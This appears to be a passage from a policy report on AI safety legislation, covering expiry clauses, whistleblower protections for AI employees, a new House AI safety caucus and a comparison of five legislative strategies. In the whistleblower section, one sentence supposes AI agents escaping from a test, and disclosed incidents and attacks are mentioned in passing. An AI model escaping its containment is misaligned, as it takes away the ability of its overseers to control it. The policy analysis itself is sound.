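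Which side benefits from an expiry date depends on which provision expires. In the June draft of the Great American AI Act, the clause that overrode state laws would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it. If Congress had then failed to agree, the states would have got their powers back.

A scheduled review is weaker because it requires officials to reconsider the law but not to change it. From 2029, the Illinois agency that administers SB 315 must report every year on incidents and may recommend amendments. The Montreal Protocol's reviews achieved more because the treaty let its members tighten limits without negotiating a new treaty.

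### Mobilising insiders

Employees may know about a danger long before outside experts could discover it. Jeffrey Wigand, a former head of research at Brown & Williamson, testified in Mississippi's tobacco lawsuit in 1995 that the company's executives knew nicotine was addictive. CBS at first held back an interview with him because its lawyers feared a lawsuit over his confidentiality agreement. Brown & Williamson sued Wigand and dropped the case only as part of a settlement in 1997.

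Whistleblower laws try to make speaking out less risky for employees. The Illinois amendment bars frontier developers from using contracts to silence employees who manage serious safety risks, and from punishing them for reporting a grave danger or a breach of the law. These employees may report to state or federal authorities, their managers, or certain colleagues. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously within the company and tell them each month what the company has done in response. California has similar rules, but New York left them out of its law.

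The protection has gaps. An engineer who happens to notice that agents have escaped from a test may not count as someone who manages safety risks, and would have to rely on general employment law. The list of people an employee may tell doesn't include journalists, so the protection would not have covered Wigand's interview with CBS.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter makes it harder to dismiss concern about AI as the view of people who don't understand the technology, but legislators may still need test results or internal documents to judge whether the signatories are right. None of the three state laws limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a legislator who shared the signatories' concern about pace would have to write a different kind of rule.

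An earlier letter had a more visible result. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to raise concerns. California and Illinois now require both. The letter was not the only cause, because Newsom's experts had also recommended whistleblower protection.

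An effect on the wider debate is harder to find. In September 2026 a former Anthropic researcher said that developers were "gambling with our lives", and the ten House members sent their letter within days. But FedScoop reported that the letter relied on incidents that companies had disclosed. Don Beyer, who led the letter, later cited both the attacks and the warnings from company researchers. Legislators may find disclosed incidents easier to use than an employee's opinion.

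### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, also co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety with George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) announced the caucus on November 19. It aims to draft and endorse safety bills, advise members' offices, and bring in developers and independent experts to brief Congress soon after an incident. Eight of its 29 founding members, including Moran, are Republicans, based on the count in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026).

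The caucus could make several other strategies work better. Its members could keep a bill ready, settle disputes over it before a crisis, and hear from insiders. It also gives members outside the relevant committees a way to take part without taking power from the committee chairs, which may be why it has avoided the fight over a select panel. Support from House Republicans might also help reassure the few Republican senators whose votes a bill would need.

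The caucus is still an informal group, with no power to subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor. House rules do not let it have its own budget or staff, and it has to register again with each new Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, by contrast, employed its own experts and advised members of Congress on science and technology from 1972 until 1995, when a new Republican majority cut off its funding.

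### How the five strategies compare

| Strategy | Speed | Durability | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| States and cities first | Illinois acted in 17 months, but its main duties begin in 2028 | Good for smoking bans; uncertain for AI, because Congress can preempt | Strong for smoking; promising for AI |
| Dividing the industry | DuPont took over a decade to accept limits; OpenAI changed its position in about two years | Good if companies invest in complying | Moderate, because their motives are disputed |
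| A bill ready for a crisis | Months after a crisis, but the crisis may take years to come | Good once the law passes | Moderate; most examples are cases in which it worked |
| Triggers agreed in advance | Fast if the rule applies automatically | Poor if legislators can suspend it or companies can change it | Mixed: the ozone treaty succeeded, saccharin did not |
| Mobilising insiders | Unpredictable | Legal protection lasts; attention to a letter may not | Strong for exposing tobacco companies; weak so far for AI laws |

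For AI, starting in the states has worked best so far. Three states have imposed binding duties on frontier developers, while Congress has imposed none. The strategies also depend on one another. State laws gave developers a reason to want national rules, and developers' support probably helped Illinois keep its audit requirement. A federal law that barred stricter state rules could undo much of this.
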